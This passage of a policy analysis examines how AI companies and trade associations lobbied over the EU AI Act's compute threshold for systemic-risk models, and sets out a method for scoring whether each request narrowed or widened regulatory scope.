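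Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion, which is normal practice, but the initial disagreement shows how much judgement the labels involve. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection (ten articles) and 3 per cent of the Reuters sample (about two).

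The study does not code what lobbyists asked for. Its lobbying label covers any communication meant to influence a decision, so letters in favor of higher and lower thresholds would count alike. The Reuters sample also stops before the Commission's 2025 guidelines and California's SB 53, and it skips the summer of 2024, when the dispute over SB 1047 peaked. Birhane and her co-authors say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

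The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gives nine leading AI companies letter grades for safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For earlier editions, it also compiled sheets on how companies had engaged with regulation. The first sheet, *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), relies largely on press reports and open letters, and the institute noted where it found nothing public.

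The institute updated the sheet after California passed SB 53. The sheet briefly describes each company's position on each law, such as support, opposition or "no public stance". Some descriptions mention a scope change, such as an exemption for open-source models, but the institute does not code the type or direction of these changes.

A firm's recorded position also depends on where the compiler files a document. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but its next entry, under a different heading, describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align the state with federal and global rules instead of adding its own requirements. Zach Stein-Perlman, who inventories AI companies' policy advocacy on his site AI Lab Watch, classes OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. Both compilers relied on public information.

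Stein-Perlman's inventory is more useful as an index, because it links to many of the original letters and statements. It mostly sorts companies into supporters and opponents of each law. It also notes the formal positions that companies register with California's legislature, such as "Support If Amended". That position shows a company wants changes, but a reader has to find the letter to learn whether any of those changes concerned the threshold.

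Tran and colleagues studied the evidence cited in comments, not the positions taken. They found that business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They concluded that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies win by flooding agencies with technical material. This conclusion does not cover what companies achieve in meetings.

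None of these studies codes whether a firm wanted a threshold raised or lowered, so none can settle the dispute between the two arguments.

### What the record leaves out

Private lobbying is the largest gap in the record, and it probably hides requests for exemptions more than requests for strict rules. A firm that asks for a strict rule can present the request as responsible, whatever its motive, so it has reason to publish it. Asking for an exemption from a safety law is more embarrassing. The public record therefore likely understates how often firms try to escape a threshold. This bias is not certain, because a firm that wanted a rule aimed at a particular competitor would also prefer to ask in private.

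Trade associations' positions are also hard to attribute to individual firms. Their members have different models, revenues and opinions, and a joint letter may reflect a compromise or the wishes of whichever members cared most. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless records the association TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google, and describes Meta as having opposed New York's RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups". Membership does not show that a company asked for a particular clause, though these attributions may well be right, since an association lets a company oppose a popular bill without putting its name to the letter. An executive's personal view can also be hard to separate from the company's position. The evidence that xAI supported a bill in 2024 is a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

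Firms' positions also change with the political climate. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Amba Kak, who co-directs the institute and favours AI regulation, argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for company chiefs to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". If she is right, a company might endorse a modest law because it expects a harsher one, and its endorsement would be weak evidence of the threshold it would choose without that pressure. A firm's preference also shifts as its models grow, so a record of its position is nearly useless as evidence without a date.

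Finally, as with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, a firm's request does not reveal its motive. Companies choose the reasons in their submissions to persuade officials, and technical accuracy is a better argument to put to a regulator than cost. Getting the rule it wanted doesn't reveal a firm's motive either. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. Private emails could show why a firm made a request, but few are available, so the practical substitute is to check whether the firm stood to gain from it.

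### How to score a request

The scoring rule records three things about each request. The first is the kind of scope change: the threshold number, what counts towards it, the metric, the entity test or the exemptions. The second is the request's direction, compared with the draft or law in force on the day it was made. A request is "narrower" if it would cover fewer models or firms, "wider" if it would cover more, "keep" if it defends the existing text, and "unclear" if the effect depends on details the firm did not give.

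The last entry records whether the firm was near the threshold at that date. A firm was near if the change it asked for would alter its own regulatory status, or that of a model it already had or could expect to release next. Much of this information comes from published estimates of training compute, and the entry is "unknown" where no estimate exists. The companies below are invented.

| Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | What it fits |
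|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with a flagship at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and two models at 4 × 10^25 asks the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 | The number | Narrower | Yes | Burden avoidance |
| A firm whose only model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP asks the EU to stay at 10^25 | The number | Keep | No | A regulatory moat, or real concern about risk |
| A firm with $20 billion in revenue asks a state to raise its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million | The entity test | Narrower | No | Neither, and it counts against a moat |
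| A firm with a model just above 10^25 asks to replace compute with a capability test it does not describe | The metric | Unclear | Unknown | Nothing, until the firm describes the test |

A signed submission counts as the firm's own position, and so does a paper that a register links to the firm. An association's letter counts only as the association's position unless a member firm makes the same request itself. A press report counts as weaker evidence than the document it describes. Opposition to a whole bill gets no threshold score, because a firm can oppose a law for reasons unrelated to its threshold. Requests for lighter or heavier duties go in a separate entry.

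The rule does not depend on whether the firm got what it wanted. Officials have their own reasons for changing a text, and they often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

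## What did firms ask for while the EU was writing its threshold?

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, had no compute threshold and regulated AI by use. Hiring software, for example, could be classed as "high-risk" and carry heavy duties, while most other software would carry few or none. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Companies therefore began by lobbying over whether the law should cover such models at all. The dispute over tiers and thresholds began only in late 2023, in the last months of negotiation.

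### Keeping general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, changed their approach several times. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written shortly after the political deal of December 2023, describes their drafts. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, excluded general-purpose AI from its draft. France chaired next and extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept that approach in December 2022 but left the details to later rules. Under the Council's version, a developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its usage policy.

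OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper with the same complaint. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote of the precursor to ChatGPT, though it conceded that others could use the model for high-risk purposes. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the paper, which TIME had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

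OpenAI wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted the high-risk category to exclude some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the amendment and instead created a separate category, with fewer duties, for "foundation models", the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category.

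The Future of Life Institute dates this lobbying to 2023 and describes it as a defence of models such as GPT-4, probably because TIME published the paper that year. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released GPT-4, when the draft law contained no compute threshold. The paper is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep its products out of the high-risk class, but it doesn't show where the company would have set a FLOP threshold.

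Google and Microsoft had both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build the underlying general-purpose system. Microsoft told the Czech presidency in an open letter that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2023, Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

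This request would have moved compliance costs from model developers to their customers, who are often smaller. But it would have relieved every developer, including newcomers, so a firm that wanted regulation to hold back rival developers had no reason to ask for it.

### The tiers of October 2023

After the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, its negotiators met the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament wanted every provider of a foundation model to assess foreseeable risks and involve independent experts. Companies sent position papers to the member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests.

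In early September Google wanted the law to cover only "the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Under that wording, the law would not have covered even the most capable model unless someone deployed it for a high-risk use. On 11 September Microsoft (2023) asked negotiators to reconsider the mandatory use of independent experts and to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" with "identified risks". It also asked for an exemption for models that a company had not placed on the market. Meta sent member states a 134-page document that put its proposed wording beside the three institutions' drafts and gave reasons for each change.

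Spain, then chairing the Council, circulated a three-tier plan for a trilogue on 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that all foundation models would have had transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have had more. The remaining tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale". Negotiators were considering regular outside vetting and independent audits for the very capable models. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would be in that group, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

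Microsoft responded to the plan in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press first reported it. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the date as proof that the company had inside knowledge. In the paper, Microsoft said the Act should regulate foundation models by "focusing only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". It was accepting duties for the most advanced models, including any that it sold, and asking negotiators to exempt the rest.

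Google (2023) took a different line that month, asking negotiators to reject the tier for systems at scale and calling FLOP counts, training data and user numbers unsuitable criteria. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. Corporate Europe Observatory describes Google's request as a call to reject the tier for advanced models. That is not the tier Google named, but the practical difference is small because Google also wanted to confine binding rules to systems deployed in high-risk applications.

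Trade associations also objected to the tiers. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, warned negotiators on 23 October against "overlapping layers of obligations" for foundation models and general-purpose systems. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote against the two-tier approach in November.

### The French, German and Italian paper

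In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. Reuters reported on the 18th that it had seen a joint paper in which they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up, but their commitments would then be binding. The governments wanted no sanctions at first. The commitments would have covered large and small providers alike, so the paper rejected a special tier for the largest.

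According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would have had to publish data sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. The three governments wanted the law itself to cover general-purpose systems and their uses, not the underlying models. That was close to what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had been asking for since 2022.

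Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies, which observers took to mean Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had launched in May 2023, raised €105 million within about four weeks and still had 18 employees that autumn. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the planned rules "de facto" prohibited European language models from emerging. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate compliance costs.

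Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch opposed the tiers. In *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*, he argued that they would do little to make AI applications safer. He wanted rules for the applications, and expected their makers to demand safe models from suppliers.

Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million to build European language models, joined the European AI Forum's statement on the Spanish plan, along with Lengoo and Nyonic. Its influence on the German government is harder to establish than Mistral's on the French. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes a meeting in October at which French, German and Italian officials discussed AI with industry, after which the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". His remark is weak evidence of what Aleph Alpha requested. The joint paper,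 which became known through leaks, records what the governments wanted, so it cannot substitute for a submission by either start-up.

### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The idea of a compute threshold entered the talks late. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, with suggesting that capable models be regulated by compute. It also cites a July 2023 research paper that proposed treating any model above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The EU negotiators debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

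Thresholds across that range would have produced very different laws. At 10^26, the top tier would have been empty until 2025. A threshold of 10^21 would have included models trained with a hundredth of the compute at which the Commission now begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The article assumes that a threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate supports this. Covering the best-known model on the market was probably part of the figure's appeal. Negotiators could not be sure which other models it covered because, according to a Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, developers rarely disclosed enough about their compute.

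Negotiators also considered criteria other than compute. In early November, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria for "high-impact" models, each with a firm threshold, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. The alternatives to compute were test results, the number of parameters and the number of users. One version presumed that a model was high-impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. That would have measured a company's commercial reach, so a widely sold model could have met the threshold with little training compute.

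The three governments' opposition had stalled the talks by the end of November. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*. By then the Commission had proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. A later version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December and became public unofficially. It already contained the 10^25 presumption, the provider's right to contest it and the Commission's power to change the figure. The number of business users moved to a list of criteria for individual decisions, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

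The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December and kept the 10^25 figure in the Act they adopted in 2024. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported that the Commission called the figure an initial threshold and that officials expected to combine it with other benchmarks over time.

Google failed to keep compute out of the law, and Microsoft failed to win an exemption for less capable models, whose developers still had documentation and copyright duties. Both firms had some success on other points, since the compromise did not require independent experts and let developers use codes of practice to show that they complied.

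### Which way the requests pointed

There was no FLOP threshold before December 2023, so "near the line" in this table means that the request would have changed the duties on the firm's own models.

| Firm and date | Request | Direction | Near the line? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2022 | Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Narrower | Yes, through GPT-3 and Dall-E 2 | Company paper, released on request |
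| Microsoft, late 2022 | No section on general-purpose AI | Narrower | Yes | Open letter, reported by the press |
| Google, September 2023 | Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Narrower | Yes | Company paper, released on request |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | Cover only the most capable models | Narrower | Unknown for its smaller models; the most capable stay covered | Company paper, released on request |
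| Google, October 2023 | Drop the tier for systems at scale and the compute criteria | Narrower | Yes | Company paper, released on request |
| Meta, 2022–2023 | Lighter duties and an exemption for open-source models | Narrower | Yes | Future of Life Institute's summary |
| Mistral, late 2023 | Rules for applications instead of models | Narrower | Yes for the general duties, no for the top tier | Press interview |

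None of the seven rests on a leak. The leaked documents are the three governments' paper and the compromise drafts.

In this record, no leading American firm asks the EU for a lower threshold or heavier duties. The finding covers only OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, because the Future of Life Institute lists nothing for Anthropic on the AI Act and no public stance for xAI. Others did ask for stricter frontier rules. For example, Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, gave the negotiators four proposals for regulating frontier models on behalf of a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk. A firm's request for heavier duties could still be missing from the files, because individual members of the Parliament, unlike the Commission and some governments, do not have to answer freedom of information requests. OpenAI alone had seven meetings with members in 2023.

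Outside the EU, some of the same firms asked for heavier regulation. Sam Altman proposed licensing to the US Congress in May 2023, the same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. In October, Microsoft backed coordinated global licensing of frontier models in a document for the UK's AI safety summit, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). These statements are the best evidence for the moat argument from this period because both concerned licensing, but neither was a response to a draft law. When the same companies commented on specific draft clauses in Brussels, they asked for fewer duties.

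Google and Microsoft both preferred a tier for only the most capable models, and both would have been in it. Google wanted the tier to apply only to high-risk uses, which would have removed most of its effect. In October, Microsoft asked negotiators to exempt smaller developers from the Parliament's text, which covered every developer of a foundation model, including start-ups such as Mistral. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals should have defended that text. Microsoft may have judged that some duties were coming and that a tier for only the most capable models was the smallest version on offer.

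The European start-ups had the most to gain from such a tier, because it would have applied to their American competitors but not yet to them. Mistral opposed it anyway. The company was raising money to build larger models, and Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large 2 later crossed the 10^25 threshold, so the top tier would not have exempted it for long.

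## What have firms asked for since the EU threshold was set?

After the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, firms that disliked the 10^25 threshold could still lobby the Commission or legislators to change it. The Commission could amend the figure by delegated act or soften it through its guidelines on counting compute. Legislators could reopen the Act, and firms got the chance to ask for this when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Microsoft, Meta and several trade associations made written requests.

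### The lower threshold in the draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 set 10^22 FLOP of training compute as the threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to relying on compute at all. It called the figure "an arbitrary threshold" and pointed out that the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, expected to have to update it. BSA argued that a changing threshold would make it hard for companies, especially small ones, to plan their training runs.

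BSA preferred a qualitative test, such as whether a model's core capabilities could pose the significant risks that the Act addresses. This would have narrowed the category, because a versatile but harmless model counts as general-purpose under the Act but would not under BSA's test. BSA also wanted a company that adapts someone else's model to become a provider only if it significantly increased the model's core capabilities. It gave the example of a company that adjusts a model to filter emails.

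In its final guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission kept compute as the metric but raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the Commission was trying to counter companies' criticism of the regulatory burden. The change helped the makers of small models but made no difference to the leading firms' flagship models, which are at least a hundred times above the new threshold. A leading firm that wanted to impose costs on small developers could have defended 10^22, but neither BSA nor Microsoft did.

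### Microsoft's request for 10^26

Microsoft's most direct request was for the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It made the request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper that Germany's lobby register links to the company. The paper was sent on 23 June, which left less than six weeks for the Commission to issue a delegated act and for Parliament and the Council to consider objecting. Microsoft wrote of "accelerating" the act, so it apparently thought one was already on the way.

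Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold was too blunt and covered less capable models than the law had intended. Estimates available at the time give this some support. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list reached 10^26, so Microsoft's proposed increase to that level would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from about 31 known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose this.

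Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would have set the law's coverage back by only about 18 months. Epoch AI projected that nearly as many models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 as it had found above 10^25 when Microsoft wrote.

It is harder to say whether Microsoft was protecting its own models. It gave no training compute for any of them, so under the scoring rule their distance from the threshold is unknown. Microsoft may have had a second interest, since much of its paper is about companies that modify other developers' models or offer them on a platform. Such companies have reason to care how many of those models carry systemic-risk duties, even if they trained none of them.

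### What Microsoft wanted left out of the count

Microsoft also asked the Commission to change which compute developers count, which could have put a model below 10^25 without changing the threshold. The draft required developers to include the compute they used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Microsoft objected that developers seldom use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep.

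The difficulty is real, but it can be avoided either by leaving out all of this compute or by counting all of it, as the Commission chose to do in July. Microsoft had more success with its request that companies be allowed to rely on robust estimates of their compute. According to Meta (2025), the final guidelines tolerate a margin of 30 per cent, which Meta cited as proof that nobody can measure compute properly.

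The draft also had a rule for modified models, which Microsoft wanted to drop. A modified model could count as a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the original model and the compute used to modify it together exceeded 10^25. Microsoft objected that a company modifying a model often doesn't know how much compute the original used, because developers disclose it only to regulators. It added that a small business could become a systemic-risk provider by making a minor change to a model just below the threshold, and that companies might avoid small safety fixes for the same reason.

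These were good objections, and the Commission's final test for modifiers does not use the sum. The threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a start-up uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which would have triggered the draft rule. Under the final guidelines the start-up does not become a provider, because it has used only 22 per cent of the original compute.

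The Commission also loosened the rule for modifying models already above 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that under the draft, a company that modified such a model took on systemic-risk duties once it used a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the final rule, the limit rises with the original model's training compute. It is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model the size of GPT-4 and about 1.5 × 10^26 for one the size of Grok-3. As written, the rule would let a company use ten times the systemic-risk threshold to modify a Grok-3-sized model without becoming its provider.

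The concession had little practical effect in 2025. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no modification at the time was large enough to meet even the draft test. The concession may matter more later, as developers use more compute to modify existing models.

### A capability test that the company may choose

Microsoft said the best metric was capability evaluations, which directly measure what a model can do. It wanted the Commission to offer such a test as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. It did not want to rely fully on one yet, because benchmarks, the standard tests, go out of date quickly. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, a benchmark no longer shows which is more capable.

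If developers choose whether to use Microsoft's optional capability test, it could remove models from the systemic-risk tier but never add them. In a hypothetical case, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that performs poorly would choose the test and leave the tier. The developer of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world would stay with the compute threshold, which the model does not reach. The Commission could still designate the second model, but its existing powers allow that without Microsoft's test.

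Microsoft warned that a compute threshold risks "overlooking substantial performance gains" achieved with less compute, but its near-term proposal addressed only the opposite error, which is covering models that use a lot of compute without being very capable. For the longer term, it recommended capability evaluations as the preferred approach for everyone. Compulsory evaluations could catch capable models trained with less compute, so this request is closer to what a firm concerned with accuracy would want.

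Microsoft made a similar proposal for derived models. Under the third draft of the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for showing compliance with the Act, a company could skip the safety measures for a model it had derived from one that already complied. One condition was that the new model score no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability. Microsoft wanted this to apply only to a majority of categories, and it suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long documents, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. A derived model could then beat the original at autonomy and software engineering and still meet the condition, though it would also have to meet the Code's other conditions, including one against modifications meant to raise general capabilities.

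### A request aimed at Meta's licence

In its paper, Microsoft asked the Commission to clarify which licences qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. It said that licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as MIT and Apache, qualify, and that restrictive ones, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4, do not. Under this reading, companies that released their models under approved licences would have kept the exemption, but Meta, a competitor of Microsoft, would have lost it and taken on more duties.

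This is the closest Microsoft came to requesting a moat in its submission. But the stakes were modest, because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence. Microsoft also had a principled argument, since a licence that restricts who may use a model is not open source in the usual sense. In the same paper, it asked the Commission to interpret the ban on making money from exempt models narrowly, so that the original developer would keep its exemption if others charged for hosting or fine-tuning its model, which would have helped open-source competitors.

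### Meta's request to delete the regime

In October 2025 Meta went much further than Microsoft. In its reply to the Commission's call for evidence on the omnibus, it asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the AI Act and remove Chapter V, which contains all the rules for general-purpose models. It argued that the Act should return to regulating uses of AI, and that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and product safety could deal with the harms. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments before legislators settled on a threshold.

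Meta's objections to the 10^25 threshold were partly about measurement. Developers train on mixed hardware at different levels of numerical precision, and there is no standard method for adding up the operations. A developer that builds on another company's model may not have access to the figures it needs. These problems matter for a model close to the threshold, but much less for one like Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 is at 46 times the threshold, so no plausible error would bring it below.

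Meta also argued that compute is a poor guide to risk, since a huge model built only for translation might be harmless while a small one trained for influence operations could do serious damage. It cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and Stanford's S1 as evidence that developers can match the reasoning of leading models at a fraction of the training cost. Part of this evidence concerns inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model, which the EU does not count. The broader point about cheap, capable models still stands, but Meta did not propose an extra trigger to catch them, as a company worried about the threshold's accuracy could have done.

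In its submission, Meta used a version of the regulatory-moat argument against regulation. It said the rules for general-purpose models were "a significant barrier to enter the market" and imposed fixed costs that do not scale with a company's size or resources. If that is right, the rules protect Meta, one of the largest companies affected, yet Meta asked the EU to abolish them for every developer, including its European and Chinese competitors.

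Meta estimated that compliance would cost millions of euros and require tens of full-time technical staff for each model release, but did not show how it arrived at these figures. Its estimate is well above The Future Society's, but even €5 million would be only about 2 per cent of the investment The Future Society assumed for a 10^25 model, or 10 per cent of a €50 million training run on rented chips.

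Meta did not name a threshold it would accept. It wrote that guidance, delegated acts or "band-aid" reforms could not solve the problems, which rules out the change Microsoft wanted. Its entries in the German register are less absolute. *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), which Facebook Germany filed in June, asks for a pause and for better alignment with copyright and platform law. *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), filed two weeks before the October submission, asks the Commission to revise the Code of Practice, the guidelines and the transparency templates. Revised guidelines could narrow the scope, but Meta does not specify in its description what it wants changed in them.

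Neither of Meta's main requests succeeded. Chapter V is still law, and the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on schedule.

### Google, OpenAI and the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Google have been vaguer. Neither takes a position on 10^25 in the documents cited here, though OpenAI's language clearly points towards lighter rules. In its "EU Economic Blueprint", quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, OpenAI called on policymakers to "reset and rethink" their approach to regulating AI, keeping the rules that help AI grow and revising the others. Its German register entry, *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2024), states only a general aim of innovative and competitive regulation. Google's entry on the Code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), concerns safety standards and consistency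 between countries.

The Code gave companies a more public choice about whether to sign. Independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 interested parties, according to a Commission consultation text posted by Open Future (2025), and finished it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

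Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code on the day the Commission published its guidelines. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to RTTNews' *Meta Rejects EU AI Code, Calling It Regulatory Overreach* (2025). He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Whether a firm signed the Code of Practice is weak evidence of its position on thresholds, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries the same legal duties either way. Microsoft signed within weeks or months of asking the Commission to raise the threshold, and Mistral signed after opposing the idea of tiers in 2023. Firms probably sign because they think an agreed method of compliance is safer than an improvised one. Meta's refusal to sign is consistent with its wish to abolish the regime, but it did not take any Meta model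 out of scope.

By October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures. It did not name them, and its questions do not imply that any had broken the law. In 2023 The Future Society expected about ten providers to face the strictest duties. If most of the 30 have models above 10^25, the group is already larger than that estimate.

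### Size tests and the omnibus

The Commission's omnibus proposal would extend some small-business relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. They would get simpler technical documentation and quality management, and adjusted penalties. Germany's AI association, KIBV (2026), supported a similar extension of the Act's innovation support.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the relief to apply to companies of every size. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called company size a "deeply flawed and discriminatory" proxy for risk, arguing that the harm an AI system can do depends on its nature and use. The paper made eight recommendations and did not mention the 10^25 threshold.

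Extending the relief would have lightened large companies' duties without adding to anyone else's, which looks like burden avoidance. It would also have removed an advantage that the law gives smaller competitors, but a firm determined to hold back small rivals would more likely ask the EU to scrap the relief. CCIA's request concerns how heavy the duties are, so it gets no threshold score.

DIGITALEUROPE, another technology association, focused on timing. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) urged legislators to postpone the high-risk rules in a separate, fast-moving law and then take more time to reconsider the substance. The original Act had taken 39 months from proposal to publication, and the association feared that legislators would rush through a weak reform to secure the delay. Its proposed reforms dealt mainly with how the Act fits alongside product-safety and data-protection law, and none of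 the paper's headings concerned the compute threshold.

Legislators kept the package together, and it entered into force six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The associations got some of what they wanted. CCIA had asked for fixed dates in place of a mechanism for the Commission to bring the rules forward, and Legal 500 confirms that legislators chose fixed dates. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to apply the AI requirements for products such as machinery and radio equipment through existing product laws. The omnibus text published by the Council of the EU instead lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where such laws already protect people equally well.

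Both associations wanted to extend the Commission's proposed six-month grace period for marking AI-generated content to 12 months. Instead, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the final deadline is 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

The omnibus left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, but the Commission could still change the figure itself, so this was not simply a defeat for the firms that wanted it higher. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital laws.

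### The review of 10^25

At the end of July 2025, the Commission was planning to brief national governments on an update at a meeting on 18 September. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By then the German economy ministry had had Microsoft's paper for five weeks, but Germany had its own companies to protect, so the timing does not show that the paper persuaded anyone. A higher threshold would also help France's Mistral, whose Large 2 model is only about twice the current threshold. Microsoft and the two governments wanted the same change, although the governments wanted it for companies that compete with Microsoft's partners and products.

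German industry pressed for a revision too. Bitkom (2025), the country's digital association, asked the Commission in June to revise, at regular intervals, its methods for assessing the thresholds, and to move to a capabilities-based approach in the long term. The Lobbyregister (2026) lists OpenAI as a Bitkom member, but membership doesn't show that OpenAI shares this position. In *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, the industry federation BDI said it wanted to revise the thresholds for systemic risk. The German government later proposed revising the criteria for classifying systemic-risk models, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

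Some of the support came from people with no product to protect. Bertuzzi named Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic AI risks, among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and letting companies rebut it. A firm that asks for a revision is therefore not necessarily trying to escape regulation. A revision could also lower the threshold, so it is unclear whether Bitkom wanted a higher or lower figure when it asked for regular reviews.

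The Commission moved slowly. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. If those are the criteria for designating individual models, the Commission could raise the threshold before it improves its means of catching capable models below it.

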